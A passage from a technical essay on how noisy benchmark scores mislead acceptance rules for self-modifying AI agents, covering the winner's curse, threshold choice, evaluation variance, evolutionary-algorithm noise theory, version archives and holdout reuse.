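If the figures in the top row stayed the same for ten rounds, the agent would lose nearly 6 points, but its log would list about four accepted changes with a measured gain of 5 points each.

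### The winner's curse

A child can pass the test because it is better than its parent or because it was lucky, and the score doesn't show which. Lucky children are therefore more common among those accepted than among those tested. When the accepted children take a new test, their luck doesn't carry over, so their scores fall on average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The original scores overstate how good the selected children are, as happens with any selection based on a noisy comparison, and this is called the *winner's curse*. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes an acceptance rule for self-modifying agents, uses the related term "optimizer's curse" for repeated searches that favour lucky edits.

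The fraction *s*²/*w*² is the share of a child's measured advantage over the average edit that is likely to be real. On 100 tasks it is 4/54, or about 7%. A child with a measured gain of 5 points is 7 points above the average edit, but only about half a point of that is likely to be real, so the best estimate of its effect is a loss of 1.5 points. On 1,000 tasks the fraction is 44%, and the best estimate for the same measured gain is a true gain of about 1.1 points.

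Raising the bar makes an accepted change more likely to be good, but it also makes the score overstate the change's true effect by more. In the table, the overstatement on 1,000 tasks grows from 2.1 points with a bar of zero to 5 points with a bar of 6. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes the same pattern in online experiments, where the bias typically grows with the noise and the threshold and shrinks as the true effect grows.

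Developers who publish the score need to correct this overstatement, but it doesn't damage the agent by itself, because only the choice of modification affects the agent's capability. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss due to choosing the wrong option.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) checked a version of this model on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were to classify questions, classify bank customers' queries and solve school mathematics problems. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the highest-scoring one replaced the current version if it scored better. Another 600 tasks, not used for selection, gave a better estimate of the true effect. The comparison below covers 72 changes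 accepted in the first round.

| Tasks in the test | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The predicted and measured averages agree well, but the values for individual settings don't. With 16 tasks, the measured overstatement for bank queries was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0, though the measurement came from only a few accepted changes. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether a test is long enough than for correcting a particular score.

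### Where to set the bar

An accepted change helps on average if

*φ*(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)) > *mw*/*s*².

In the example with 1,000 tasks, any bar above about 0.9 points meets this condition. With a bar of zero, the agent would need to test parent and child on about 1,600 tasks each to break even.

But the break-even bar isn't the best one. With a bar of 0.9, the children that score between 0.9 and 2.5 points above their parents are harmful on average, and they use up the gains from the higher scorers. Developers should accept a child only if the best estimate of its own effect is positive. Setting −*m* + (*s*²/*w*²)(*g* + *m*) above zero and solving for *g* gives the best bar:

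*c* = *mq*²/*s*².

Hu and Tang derive this bar, and *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) gives the same formula for companies that test changes to their websites. The bar is 2.5 points with 1,000 tasks and 25 points with 100. Only about one child in 8,400 would pass the 25-point bar, so an agent with a 100-task test would do better to stop editing itself.

If edits help on average, *m* is negative and the best bar lies below zero, so developers should accept some children that score slightly worse than their parents. Rong He's estimates for the working children of the Darwin Gödel Machine (an average gain of 1.1 points, a spread of 6.4, and test noise of about 3.3) would put the bar at −0.3. The average is uncertain, but any plausible value keeps the bar within a point of zero because the spread is large relative to the noise. For that system, keeping a child if it scored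 higher than its parent would have been close to the best rule for a single decision.

The right bar for accepting a modification can also change from round to round. In Hu and Tang's question-classification runs, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on a one-sentence starting instruction. Across their tasks, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and later rewrites lowered scores by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. A bar that suited the first round would therefore have been too low for later rounds.

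Many developers would instead ask whether the gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that noise alone would produce a gain this large less than 5% of the time. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) shows that a significance threshold chosen for the purpose can reproduce the best decisions, but 5% is not special. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the best bar corresponds to a level of 13%. Using 5% raises the bar to 3.7 points and cuts the gain per proposal by about a fifth. With 100 tasks, 5% is far too lenient, because the children that pass its bar of 11.6 points still lose 0.8 points on average.

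This happens because a 5% significance level limits only the share of useless edits that pass. The share of accepted edits that are useless also depends on how many of the proposed edits help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed edits help and the rest do nothing. About 50 of the useless edits will pass, so even if all 10 helpful ones pass too, about five of every six accepted edits will be useless.

### How much agents' scores vary

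In the example, noise comes from a simple count of passes and failures. To measure the noise in a real test of coding agents, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three language models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They tried each model with two sets of surrounding code and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

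The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. One agent averaged 23.9% but scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. At the median, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so an edit that had no effect on performance would still appear to gain 2 points or more about once in six tries.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding and the way computers group requests can still change a token, and the rest of the attempt then diverges. In one case, two runs of the same agent began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

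Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. They assume median noise, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Judging one edit with nine runs each for the parent and child takes 9,000 attempted repairs.

The amount of noise differs on other benchmarks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale for five runs of one coding agent, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up programs, reports standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, and its top agent's scores ranged from 32.7 to 40.2. Scores on single tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

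*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises developers to measure the noise of their own test before treating a small difference as an improvement. This is easy with a self-modifying agent, because developers can repeatedly test an exact copy of the parent as if it were a child. Any measured gain is then noise, and the spread of these gains estimates *q* for that set of tasks.

The computers that run the test can also shift a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added 1.5 points. Adding more tasks won't average out this error. If the developers tested the parent on a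 smaller machine, every child may seem to have improved. They can avoid this by running the parent again alongside the child, on identical machines.

### Ways to make the test more accurate

The easiest way to improve the test is to give parent and child the same tasks. Tasks that are easy enough for both to solve, or too hard for either, add nothing to the difference between their scores, so only tasks that one solves and the other fails contribute noise. If these make up a share *v* of all tasks and the true effect is small, the variance of the difference is about *v*/*n*, compared with 0.5/*n* for separate tests of an agent that solves half its tasks. In He's analysis, a typical edit by the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the outcome of about 13 tasks in 58, so *v* was about 0.22.

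*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many benchmarks, the variance of a paired comparison on *n* tasks is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of tasks a model solves. That is half the variance of a comparison on separate tasks, so pairing reduces variance about as much as doubling the number of tasks. A parent and child may disagree on fewer tasks than unrelated models do, in which case pairing reduces the variance further.

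Repeated runs reduce a different part of the noise. Wang separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which arises because another sample of questions would have been easier or harder. Repetition averages out only prediction noise, but this is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so repetition can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level without pairing or repeated runs. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

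Rerunning one fixed set of tasks, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, measures only prediction noise. Data noise also matters, because capability means performance on new tasks, not just on those 500.

The next table compares these choices for the repair agent. In the paired rows, parent and child disagree on 20% of tasks, and prediction noise makes up four fifths of the variance. Each row uses the best bar for its test.

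| Test | Attempts per edit | *q* (points) | Best bar | Gain per proposal | Attempts per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 tasks, once | 200 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.002 | 105,000 |
| Same 100 tasks, ten times | 2,000 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.034 | 59,000 |
| 1,000 separate tasks each | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.039 | 51,000 |
| Same 1,000 tasks, once | 2,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.087 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 separate tasks each | 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.140 | 143,000 |

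For a given number of attempts, adding new tasks is better than repeating the same ones, because it reduces both kinds of noise. Repeats make sense when tasks are scarce, as they often are for agents. The organisers of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard require at least five attempts at every task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

A very accurate test can be inefficient. The agent gains more from each proposal when each version is tested on its own 10,000 tasks than when both share 1,000, but it needs over six times as many repairs per point gained. Even the most efficient option here takes about 23,000 repairs to gain one point, because 84% of the edits do harm and the helpful ones bring only small gains. Better edits would reduce that number, and might do so with less effort than a longer test.

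### The cost of a strict rule

Raising the bar takes no extra computation, but it discards more good edits. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the edits accepted with a bar of 6 gain 2 points on average, the best figure in the first table, but 98% of helpful edits are discarded. A developer who looked only at the quality of accepted edits would choose this bar, even though the agent gains about a fifth as much per proposal as it would with a bar of 2.5.

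*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a strict rule that works like a series of bets. Parent and child attempt the same tasks, and the rule bets only when one succeeds and the other fails. It starts with one unit of money and bets half of what it has on the child each time. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The rule accepts the child once the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins. If the child is no better than its parent, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Developers can therefore check the result after every task and stop early without weakening the guarantee.

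ZayxShawn compared this betting rule with "keep it if it scores higher" on small Qwen models that solved school mathematics problems by following written instructions. The starting instructions contained one harmful line, and a separate language model proposed one change to them in each round. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the simple rule accepted 3.4 changes per run, 33% of which made results worse on a separate set of 120 problems. The betting rule accepted only the removal of the harmful line. Both rules produced the same 57-point gain because removing that line outweighed the effects of all the other changes.

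With a milder planted fault, the simple rule gained 18 points and the betting rule 14. ZayxShawn describes the smaller gain as a tradeoff for avoiding harmful changes, and advises against the betting rule when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost about 5 points.

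Hu and Tang found less reason to be strict. In their preregistered runs on question classification, a significance test at the 5% level led to lower final scores than the simple rule, by 7.4 points with a smaller model and 12.3 with a larger one. To pass an exact test at that level, a child that loses no tasks to its parent must still win at least five, so short tests are likely to reject moderate gains. The models also didn't show the clear decline that ZayxShawn reports. On bank queries with a 16-task test, the simple rule left them 0.6 points below their starting level, which is within the margin of error.

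Even a bar calculated from earlier measurements of *m* and *s* didn't help over whole runs. With 16 tasks, it ended about 2 points behind the simple rule, a difference that chance could explain. Such bars did improve isolated decisions on fresh tasks, the case the formula describes. Hu and Tang reused the same test in every round, and suggest that the current version's lucky score may already act as a hidden bar.

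Researchers in evolutionary computation had seen a similar gap. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) discusses *threshold selection*, in which a child replaces its parent only if it scores better by a set margin. Earlier work had found that it improved single steps on some problems, but its value over a whole search was still unclear.

### Effects that don't follow a bell curve

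The formula assumes that the effects of edits are spread evenly around their average. Suppose that 80% of edits lose 1 point and 20% lose 6. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, as in the example, but no edit helps. If parent and child are each tested on 1,000 separate tasks, and the child must score at least 3 points higher to be accepted, the formula predicts that an accepted edit gains 0.8 points on average. It actually loses about 1 point, because nearly all the accepted children have a 1-point loss and passed by luck.

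The effects of real edits may be skewed toward harm. Hu and Tang found that occasional disastrous rewrites gave the distribution a long harmful tail. A bell curve with the same standard deviation then overstates how far a good score can be trusted, and their predictions were nearly twice as accurate when they used the measured effects instead. Developers who have tested a few hundred child agents on many tasks can likewise simulate the acceptance rule on the effects they measured.

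Harm outside the tested tasks is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of the repair agent's edits also break its handling of a kind of program that the test doesn't include, lowering its capability by 40 points. The average hidden loss is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points per accepted change, which cancels the gain from the rule with 1,000 tasks and a bar of 3. More tasks of the same kinds wouldn't reveal the damage. A higher bar wouldn't filter it out either, but each accepted change would have a larger visible gain to offset it. The hidden loss raises the best bar from 2.5 to 4.3 points and reduces the expected gain per proposal from 0.039 to about 0.009.

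The calculation is too optimistic if high-scoring edits are more likely to cause hidden damage. For example, an agent that stops checking for unusual files might finish more of the test within its time limit but fail on those files later.

*SAGE* requires a child to show a positive gain, pass a paired significance test, and keep the share of tasks that get worse below a fixed limit. The limit prevents a child from making up for many broken tasks by repairing others, but it covers only the tasks in the test. ZayxShawn notes that the betting rule likewise gives no assurance about anything the test doesn't measure.

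Finding rare damage requires a separate check of many children on unusual tasks. If 2% of edits cause hidden damage, a developer who examines 30 children has a 55% chance of finding none. With 150 children, that chance falls to 5%.

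## Choosing which versions to keep

A noisy test will sometimes let a harmful edit through. The damage lasts only if the agent can't return to an earlier version, which depends on which older versions the developers keep.

| What the developers keep | How a harmful change gets in | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest version, whatever its score | Every harmful edit gets in | A later edit repairs it |
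| One version, replaced when a child scores higher | The child scores high or the parent scores low by luck | A later edit repairs it |
| A population of versions | A damaged child outscores a sound version by luck | Its descendants lose out to sound versions, if any are left |
| An archive of every version | As above, or the agent restarts from a damaged version with a lucky score | The agent returns to an earlier version |

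The first arrangement fails if edits are harmful on average. The repair agent from the last section, whose edits lose 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 2, would lose 20 points in ten rounds. It could instead make several children per round and always move to the highest scorer. With a perfect test, four children would let it break even, because the best of four values from a bell curve is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. If each child attempts only 100 tasks, the agent needs about 170 children per round to break even, because chance affects the scores.

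### How little noise a single lineage tolerates

Theorists have studied the second arrangement on a toy problem called OneMax, where each candidate is a string of *n* bits and its score is the number of ones. In each round, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one child, copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as high.

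Droste (2004), in *Analysis of the (1+1) EA for a Noisy OneMax*, added noise to the test. With probability *p*, the test scores the string with one random bit flipped, which changes the score by one. The algorithm retests the parent each time it tests a child. Droste proved that the expected time to reach the all-ones string grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* if *p* is at most of the order of log(*n*)/*n*. If *p* grows faster, the chance of finishing within any such time approaches zero as *n* grows.

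Suppose that *k* zeros remain, with *k* small compared with *n*. The algorithm gains a one when it flips a single zero and nothing else, which happens with probability about *k*/(e*n*), where e is about 2.718. It loses a one when it flips one of the many ones (probability about 1/e) and the parent's test score comes out one too low (probability about *p*), because the scores then tie and the rule accepts ties. Gains and losses balance when *k*/(e*n*) = *p*/e, which gives the limit *k* = *pn*.

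For 1,000 bits and *p* = 1%, the number of zeros in the string fluctuates around ten. Removing them all takes a run of luck, and the wait grows roughly exponentially with *pn*. When *p* is log(*n*)/*n*, *pn* is log *n*, so the wait grows only as a power of *n*. But a string with ten zeros is still 99% correct, so an algorithm that fails by Droste's standard may keep nearly everything it has gained.

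Accepting only strictly higher scores would prevent almost all of these losses. A worse child would be accepted only if the parent scored too low and the child scored too high in the same round. With ten zeros left, the algorithm would make about 9,000 gains for every loss. This works because a misread bit never shifts a score by more than one, but the errors in real tests are larger.

When errors follow a bell curve with variance *v*, the survey *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) puts the limit near *v* = 1/(4 log *n*). The difference between two scores has variance 2*v*, so the chance of misjudging a one-bit difference is roughly exp(−1/(4*v*)), which equals 1/*n* at the limit. For *n* = 1,000 bits, the limit is a standard deviation of 0.19, about a fifth of the gain from one correct bit. Scores on the repair agent's 100-task test have a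 standard deviation of about 5 points, which is more than most of the agent's edits gain.

### Where a noisy search stalls

Noise had received more attention in continuous search, where each candidate is a list of numbers. Droste refers readers to work by Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer on evolution strategies, a family of methods for such problems. Fisher's geometric model gives a simple estimate of how close a noisy continuous search can get to the best design.

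Suppose a version at distance *d* from the best design scores *d*² points below it. A random step of length *r* in *n* dimensions then loses *r*² points on average, with a standard deviation of 2*dr*/√*n*. The agent keeps a child that scores higher than its parent, and the noise in that comparison, *q*, is much larger than the effect of a step. In the last section's break-even condition, *φ*(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)) is then about 0.8 and *w* is about *q*, so the search makes progress only if

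0.8 > *nq* / (4*d*²), or *d*² > *nq* / 3.2.

The step length cancels out, so smaller steps don't help. With 20 dimensions and a noise of 1 point, the search stalls about 6 points below the best design. Using four times as many tasks halves both the noise and the shortfall.

A stricter rule can move the agent past the point where the simple rule stalls. The best bar in this model is *nq*²/(4*d*²), which is 0.8*q* at that point. When the shortfall has halved, the bar doubles to 1.6*q*, and an edit that does nothing passes about 5% of the time. At a quarter of the shortfall, the bar is 3.2*q* and fewer than one child in a thousand passes, so progress nearly stops.

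The noise might also shrink as the agent improves. *Log‐Linear Convergence and Divergence of the Scale‐Invariant (1+1)‐ES in Noisy Environments* (2011) analyses an evolution strategy under multiplicative noise, which is proportional to the quantity being measured. If *q* is a fixed fraction of *d*² in the model above, *d* also cancels out. The search then makes progress at every distance if that fraction is below 3.2/*n*, and otherwise loses ground at every distance.

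### Retesting the parent

Droste's algorithm tests both the parent and the child in each round. Storing the parent's old score would halve the number of tests, but if that score was high by luck, the algorithm can reject children that are better than the parent. Suppose the repair agent's parent has a capability of 60 and once scored 70 out of 100. The table shows how often a child scores higher than the stored 70, and how often it scores higher than a retested parent.

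| Child's capability | Beats the stored 70 | Beats a retested parent |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 60 | 2% | 47% |
| 63 | 6% | 64% |
| 70 | 46% | 92% |

Comparing children with the parent's stored score keeps out nearly all the harmful ones, but it also rejects 94% of those that are 3 points better. The stored score also rises through luck, because the lineage adopts every child that sets a new record. After 100 children whose edits change nothing, it will be around 72. Retesting the parent would probably bring its score back to near 60, and real improvements could then be accepted again.

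Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, retest the parent every round for this reason. But later that year, Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found that the (1+1) algorithm tolerates far more noise without retesting on LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. With retesting, it tolerates noise in only about log(*n*)/*n*² of its tests. With stored scores, it tolerates noise in a constant share of them. If each mutation flips one bit and noise misreads a bit in half of all tests, their upper bound is about 6*n*² rounds, compared with *n*² without noise.

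Retesting does damage here because one misread bit can ruin a good parent's score. If a parent string has 900 leading ones and the test misreads the 50th bit, the parent scores 49, and a child with a real fault at position 300 replaces it. Storing the parent's score prevents this drop. A stored score can still be too high, but only if the test misreads exactly the faulty bit, and the algorithm can correct the error later by producing a string whose true score is that high.

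In Antipov and Doerr's experiments with 512 bits, when noise affected about one test in 512, it left the retesting version at 59% of the maximum on average when time ran out. The version with stored scores always finished, even when noise affected 63% of tests. Across all the string lengths they tried, only one of its runs, with 256 bits, exceeded the time limit. The parent's score in that run had counted three zeros as ones, and the algorithm needed about 9.1 million rounds to finish.

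Their explanation requires mutation to vary the candidates more than noise varies the scores, so that a child has a fair chance of earning the inflated score. Developers can check this condition. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly meets it, since He estimates that its edits have a spread of 6.4 points and its test noise is 3.3 points. The repair agent doesn't meet it, because its edits have a spread of 2 points and the noise in its 100-task scores is 5 points.

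A third option is to retest the parent and average its scores, leaving out the one that got it accepted, because luck probably raised that score. An average of ten scores has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, which reduces the noise in a comparison with a new child from 6.9 points to 5.1.

### How populations help

In a population of *μ* parents, the (*μ*+1) algorithm makes one child per round and removes the lowest-scoring of the *μ* + 1 versions. A good version disappears only if no other version scores lower. Christian Gießen and Timo Kötzing used this to extend Droste's results. According to Antipov and colleagues, Gießen and Kötzing showed that the (*μ*+1) algorithm solves OneMax in time of order *μn* log *n* when one bit is misread with probability *p* and *μ* is at least of order log(*n*)/*p*. For the (1+*λ*) algorithm, which makes *λ* children per round from one parent, their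 proof requires *λ* to be at least of order *n* log(*n*)/*p*.

Both requirements grow as the noise falls, which makes no practical sense. Antipov and colleagues took this as a sign that nobody fully understood the problem yet, and proved a stronger result for a different kind of noise, in which each bit may be misread independently during a test, with *b* misread bits per test on average. If *b* stays constant and *λ* is at least some constant times ln *n*, the algorithm solves OneMax in asymptotically the same time as without noise.

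The population can be this small because many children are exact copies. When each bit flips with probability 1/*n*, about 37% of children receive no mutation. A child escapes both mutation and noise with probability of about exp(−1 − *b*), so the chance that none of *λ* children does is

(1 − exp(−1 − *b*))^*λ*.

The proof holds only if this is at most 1/*n*². For 1,000 bits, that requires about 34 children when noise affects a tenth of the tests (*b* = 0.1), and about 95 when it affects 63% of them (*b* = 1). The highest-scoring child is then very unlikely to score below the parent's true score. On average, about 1/(1 + *b*) of its apparent gain is real.

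The same guarantee holds for an algorithm that always discards the parent, because exact copies of the parent take its place. If an agent edits every child, no exact copies arise by chance, so its developers would have to add them to each round.

Repeated testing is another way to tolerate more noise. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) proves that averaging the results greatly widens the range of noise in which the (1+1) algorithm remains efficient. But Antipov and colleagues note that this often takes more than *n*³ tests per candidate. They cite a later result that using the median instead of the mean can reduce this to the order of log *n* when noise isn't too strong.

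*Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) reports simulations of an evolution strategy in which the best population size was above one and rose with the noise. Strong noise cut the progress of small populations by several orders of magnitude, while large populations lost little.

### What OneMax leaves out

Each bit of a OneMax string counts separately, and each wrong bit lowers the score by one point. The algorithm can undo any mistake by flipping only that bit again, which has a probability of about 1/(e*n*) per round. A harmful edit to an agent may not be so easy to reverse, especially if later edits depend on it. In OneMax, there is also always a single flip that improves an imperfect string, whereas an agent may need two edits that each do harm alone to improve.

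The mutation operator is also fixed in earlier noise theory, as *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) notes, whereas an agent's editor may get better or worse as the agent rewrites itself. The paper extends some of the theory's methods to algorithms whose candidate generator adapts during the search.

Most of these theorems also describe how time grows with *n* and leave out constant factors, so a developer can't use them to work out whether 20 versions are enough. But they suggest that a modest population may remove a weakness that makes a single lineage stall, as long as parts of the agent contribute fairly independently to its score.

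### Error thresholds in genetic algorithms

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of strings and builds each new generation by selecting parents, recombining some of them (crossover), and mutating the results. It has no fixed store of old strings, so it may be subject to Eigen's error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can't keep the best type. In *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, Cerf (2018) writes that Gabriela Ochoa's doctoral thesis demonstrated such thresholds in genetic algorithms on a wide range of problems and landscapes.

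Cerf then worked out a condition for algorithms that select by rank. In *tournament selection*, for example, the algorithm draws *t* strings at random and the fittest becomes a parent. The best string in a large population takes part in about *t* tournaments per generation and wins them all, so its selection strength *σ* is *t*. If crossover happens with probability *y* and each of *L* bits mutates with probability *u*, the number of intact offspring it leaves is about

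π = *σ*(1 − *y*)(1 − *u*)ᴸ.

The parameter π has a critical value of 1. If π is less than 1 and the fitness landscape has one sharp peak, a single best string will almost certainly disappear within a number of generations proportional to the logarithm of the population size. If π is greater than 1, the population has a fixed chance, regardless of its size, of keeping its best fitness for a time that grows exponentially with its size.

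A value above 1 requires *Lu* + *y* < ln *σ*. With tournaments of two and no crossover, a child can receive at most 0.69 mutations on average. If crossover happens 30% of the time, the limit drops to 0.34. For an agent, the measured share of undamaged children can replace the mutation term. If 40% of children are undamaged, each tournament needs at least three versions.

Cerf's algorithm ranks strings by their true fitness, whereas agents are ranked by noisy test scores, which lowers the threshold further. Suppose the best version of the repair agent has a capability of 60 and its rivals have 57. On a 100-task test, the best version outscores a rival only about two thirds of the time. In tournaments of two, its selection strength is then 1.33 instead of 2, so 75% of its children must be unharmed instead of 50%.

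Cerf defines a catastrophe as the whole population falling below a fitness that a sizeable part of it had already reached. In Berger's model, where versions die and reproduce one at a time, larger populations keep the best type for longer. With *σ* = 2 and 80% of copies intact, adding about 40 versions multiplies the best type's expected survival time by 1,000. With 60% intact, which is much closer to the threshold, the same increase takes about 360.

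Cerf recommends using more than *L* ln *L* strings and keeping π only slightly above 1, since a lower mutation rate would slow the search. He warns that these rules come from a limit of very large populations and may not fit real problems. He also mentions a simpler protection called *elitism*, in which the algorithm always carries the best string over to the next generation. This removes the threshold if the algorithm can identify the best string. With a noisy test, it carries over the string with the highest score, which may be a worse version that did well by chance.

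### Archives and rollback

An archive keeps every version instead of only the best one. If the test has no noise, the highest score in the archive can't fall, no matter how harmful the edits are, because each round adds one version and removes none. A single lineage that accepts only higher-scoring versions has the same protection, but an archive also protects agents that explore by modifying weaker versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

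This guarantee covers less than it might seem to:

- The total score can rise while the agent loses individual tasks. A child that gains ten tasks and loses five looks like an improvement.
- A test that gives the same result every time still has data noise if its tasks are only a sample of the intended ones.
- The archive has to restore the whole agent. If an outside company has replaced the language model, the old code may no longer earn its old score.

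If the test is noisy, the developers may not know which archived version is best, but they can find out later by testing the versions as often as they like.

Comparing versions many rounds apart also makes losses easier to see. In the last section's example, the repair agent lost nearly 6 points in ten rounds under a 100-task test with a bar of zero, while a typical accepted edit lost only about 1.5. Suppose the developers compare the newest version with the one from ten rounds earlier, on 1,000 tasks each. If the agent has lost 6 points, the newer version will score lower more than 99% of the time. If the developers roll back whenever the newer version scores lower, they will undo about seven in eight of these ten-round stretches. This check doubles the amount of testing and stops the decline, but the agent barely improves.

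An archive can also help developers locate damage that the regular test missed. Suppose users find that version 200 can't read a type of file that the original could. The developers can test version 100, then version 50 or 150 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. About eight tests will identify the edit that caused the fault, provided the fault is easy to detect and persisted in every later version.

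If an agent is at version 200 and edit 120 was faulty, returning to version 119 also discards the 80 edits made after it. Developers can try to reapply the useful ones, but some may depend on the faulty edit, so they need to test the rebuilt version.

### Spending 10,000 task runs

Developers with a fixed budget must choose between testing many candidates briefly and testing a few at length. Suppose the repair agent's developers can run 10,000 repair attempts. They make several children of one parent, each with a single edit, and split the attempts equally among them. As before, the edits cause an average loss of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Each child attempts its own set of tasks, and earlier tests have established the parent's capability.

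A child's score on *n* tasks has a noise variance of 2,500/*n*, so the highest scorer of *K* children has an average true effect of

−2 + 4*e*(*K*) / √(4 + 2,500/*n*),

where *e*(*K*) is the average of the highest of *K* values from a standard bell curve. The last column of the table applies if the developers keep the parent whenever the best estimate of the winner's effect is negative.

| Children | Tasks each | True effect of the highest scorer | Average gain if the parent can stay |
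|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 200 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 500 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5,000 | −0.9 | 0.3 |

Both extremes waste the budget. Some of 1,000 children are almost certainly excellent, but ten tasks are too few to identify them. With two children, the test is very accurate, but both edits will probably be harmful. Keeping the parent as an option helps most at these extremes, where the highest-scoring child is worse than its parent on average.

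More accurate ranking doesn't always lead to a better result. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) calls a round misranked if the noisy scores put the candidates in a different order from their true values. In this example, a test of 5,000 tasks puts two children in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 73% for a test of 500 tasks. The shorter test still leads to a larger gain because it lets the developers choose from 20 children.

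The best split between test length and number of children depends on how much the edits vary in quality. Shorter tests would be enough to find the good edits if they varied more, while less variation would require the developers to run longer tests on fewer children.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes searches that evolved arrangements of small language models to write code. The searches scored each candidate only once, on 25 problems, so one lucky problem added 4 percentage points. When the researchers retested the main configurations and averaged five runs, scores dropped by 5–7%. The candidate that did best on retesting didn't come from the search with the highest initial score. The paper recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate.

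Developers could instead use half the budget to test 50 children on 100 tasks each, and the other half to test the top five on 1,000 new tasks each. The highest scorer in the second test would gain about 0.9 points on average, nearly twice as much as with the best equal split in the table's third column. The short first test removes many of the worst edits, and the new tasks in the second make it less likely that developers will choose a child that scored well in the first by luck.

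## Testing over many rounds

Many agents face the same test tasks in every round. Even a reliable test becomes less reliable with reuse, because each accepted edit makes the agent fit those tasks a little better, whether or not it helps on other tasks.

### How reuse wears out a test

Someone who knows none of the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions can still learn to get about 64% of them right. They submit 200 lists of random guesses, and an examiner reveals only whether each list got more than half right. They reverse all the answers in any list that falls short, then answer each question by a majority vote of the lists. This works because each reply reveals one bit of information about the answers, and the vote combines those bits. They would still get only 50% of any other questions right.

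An agent can get the same result without planning it. Suppose an edit makes the repair agent try a certain fix first, which happens to help with six of the 100 test programs but no others. The rule keeps the edit, and the score stays higher on every retest with those programs, whereas a gain from chance variation in the model's wording would have disappeared.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) gives an idea of how large the gap can be. A language model rewrote a *harness*, the code and instructions around a model, using about 30 coding tasks for feedback. The paper's own method gained 37 points on those tasks but 20 points on tasks hidden from the process. On another benchmark, it gained 21 points on the feedback tasks and 11 on the hidden ones. These figures are rough because each task is worth more than 3 points. The winner's curse would also explain part of the gap even if the tasks had not been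 reused.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit the problem by counting bits. Suppose the developers set aside some tasks as a *holdout*, and the agent learns about them only through *k* yes-or-no replies. At most 2ᵏ series of replies are possible, so the process can end with at most 2ᵏ different agents. If each of these agents has probability *β* of getting a misleading score on the holdout, the final agent's score is misleading with probability at most 2ᵏ*β*.

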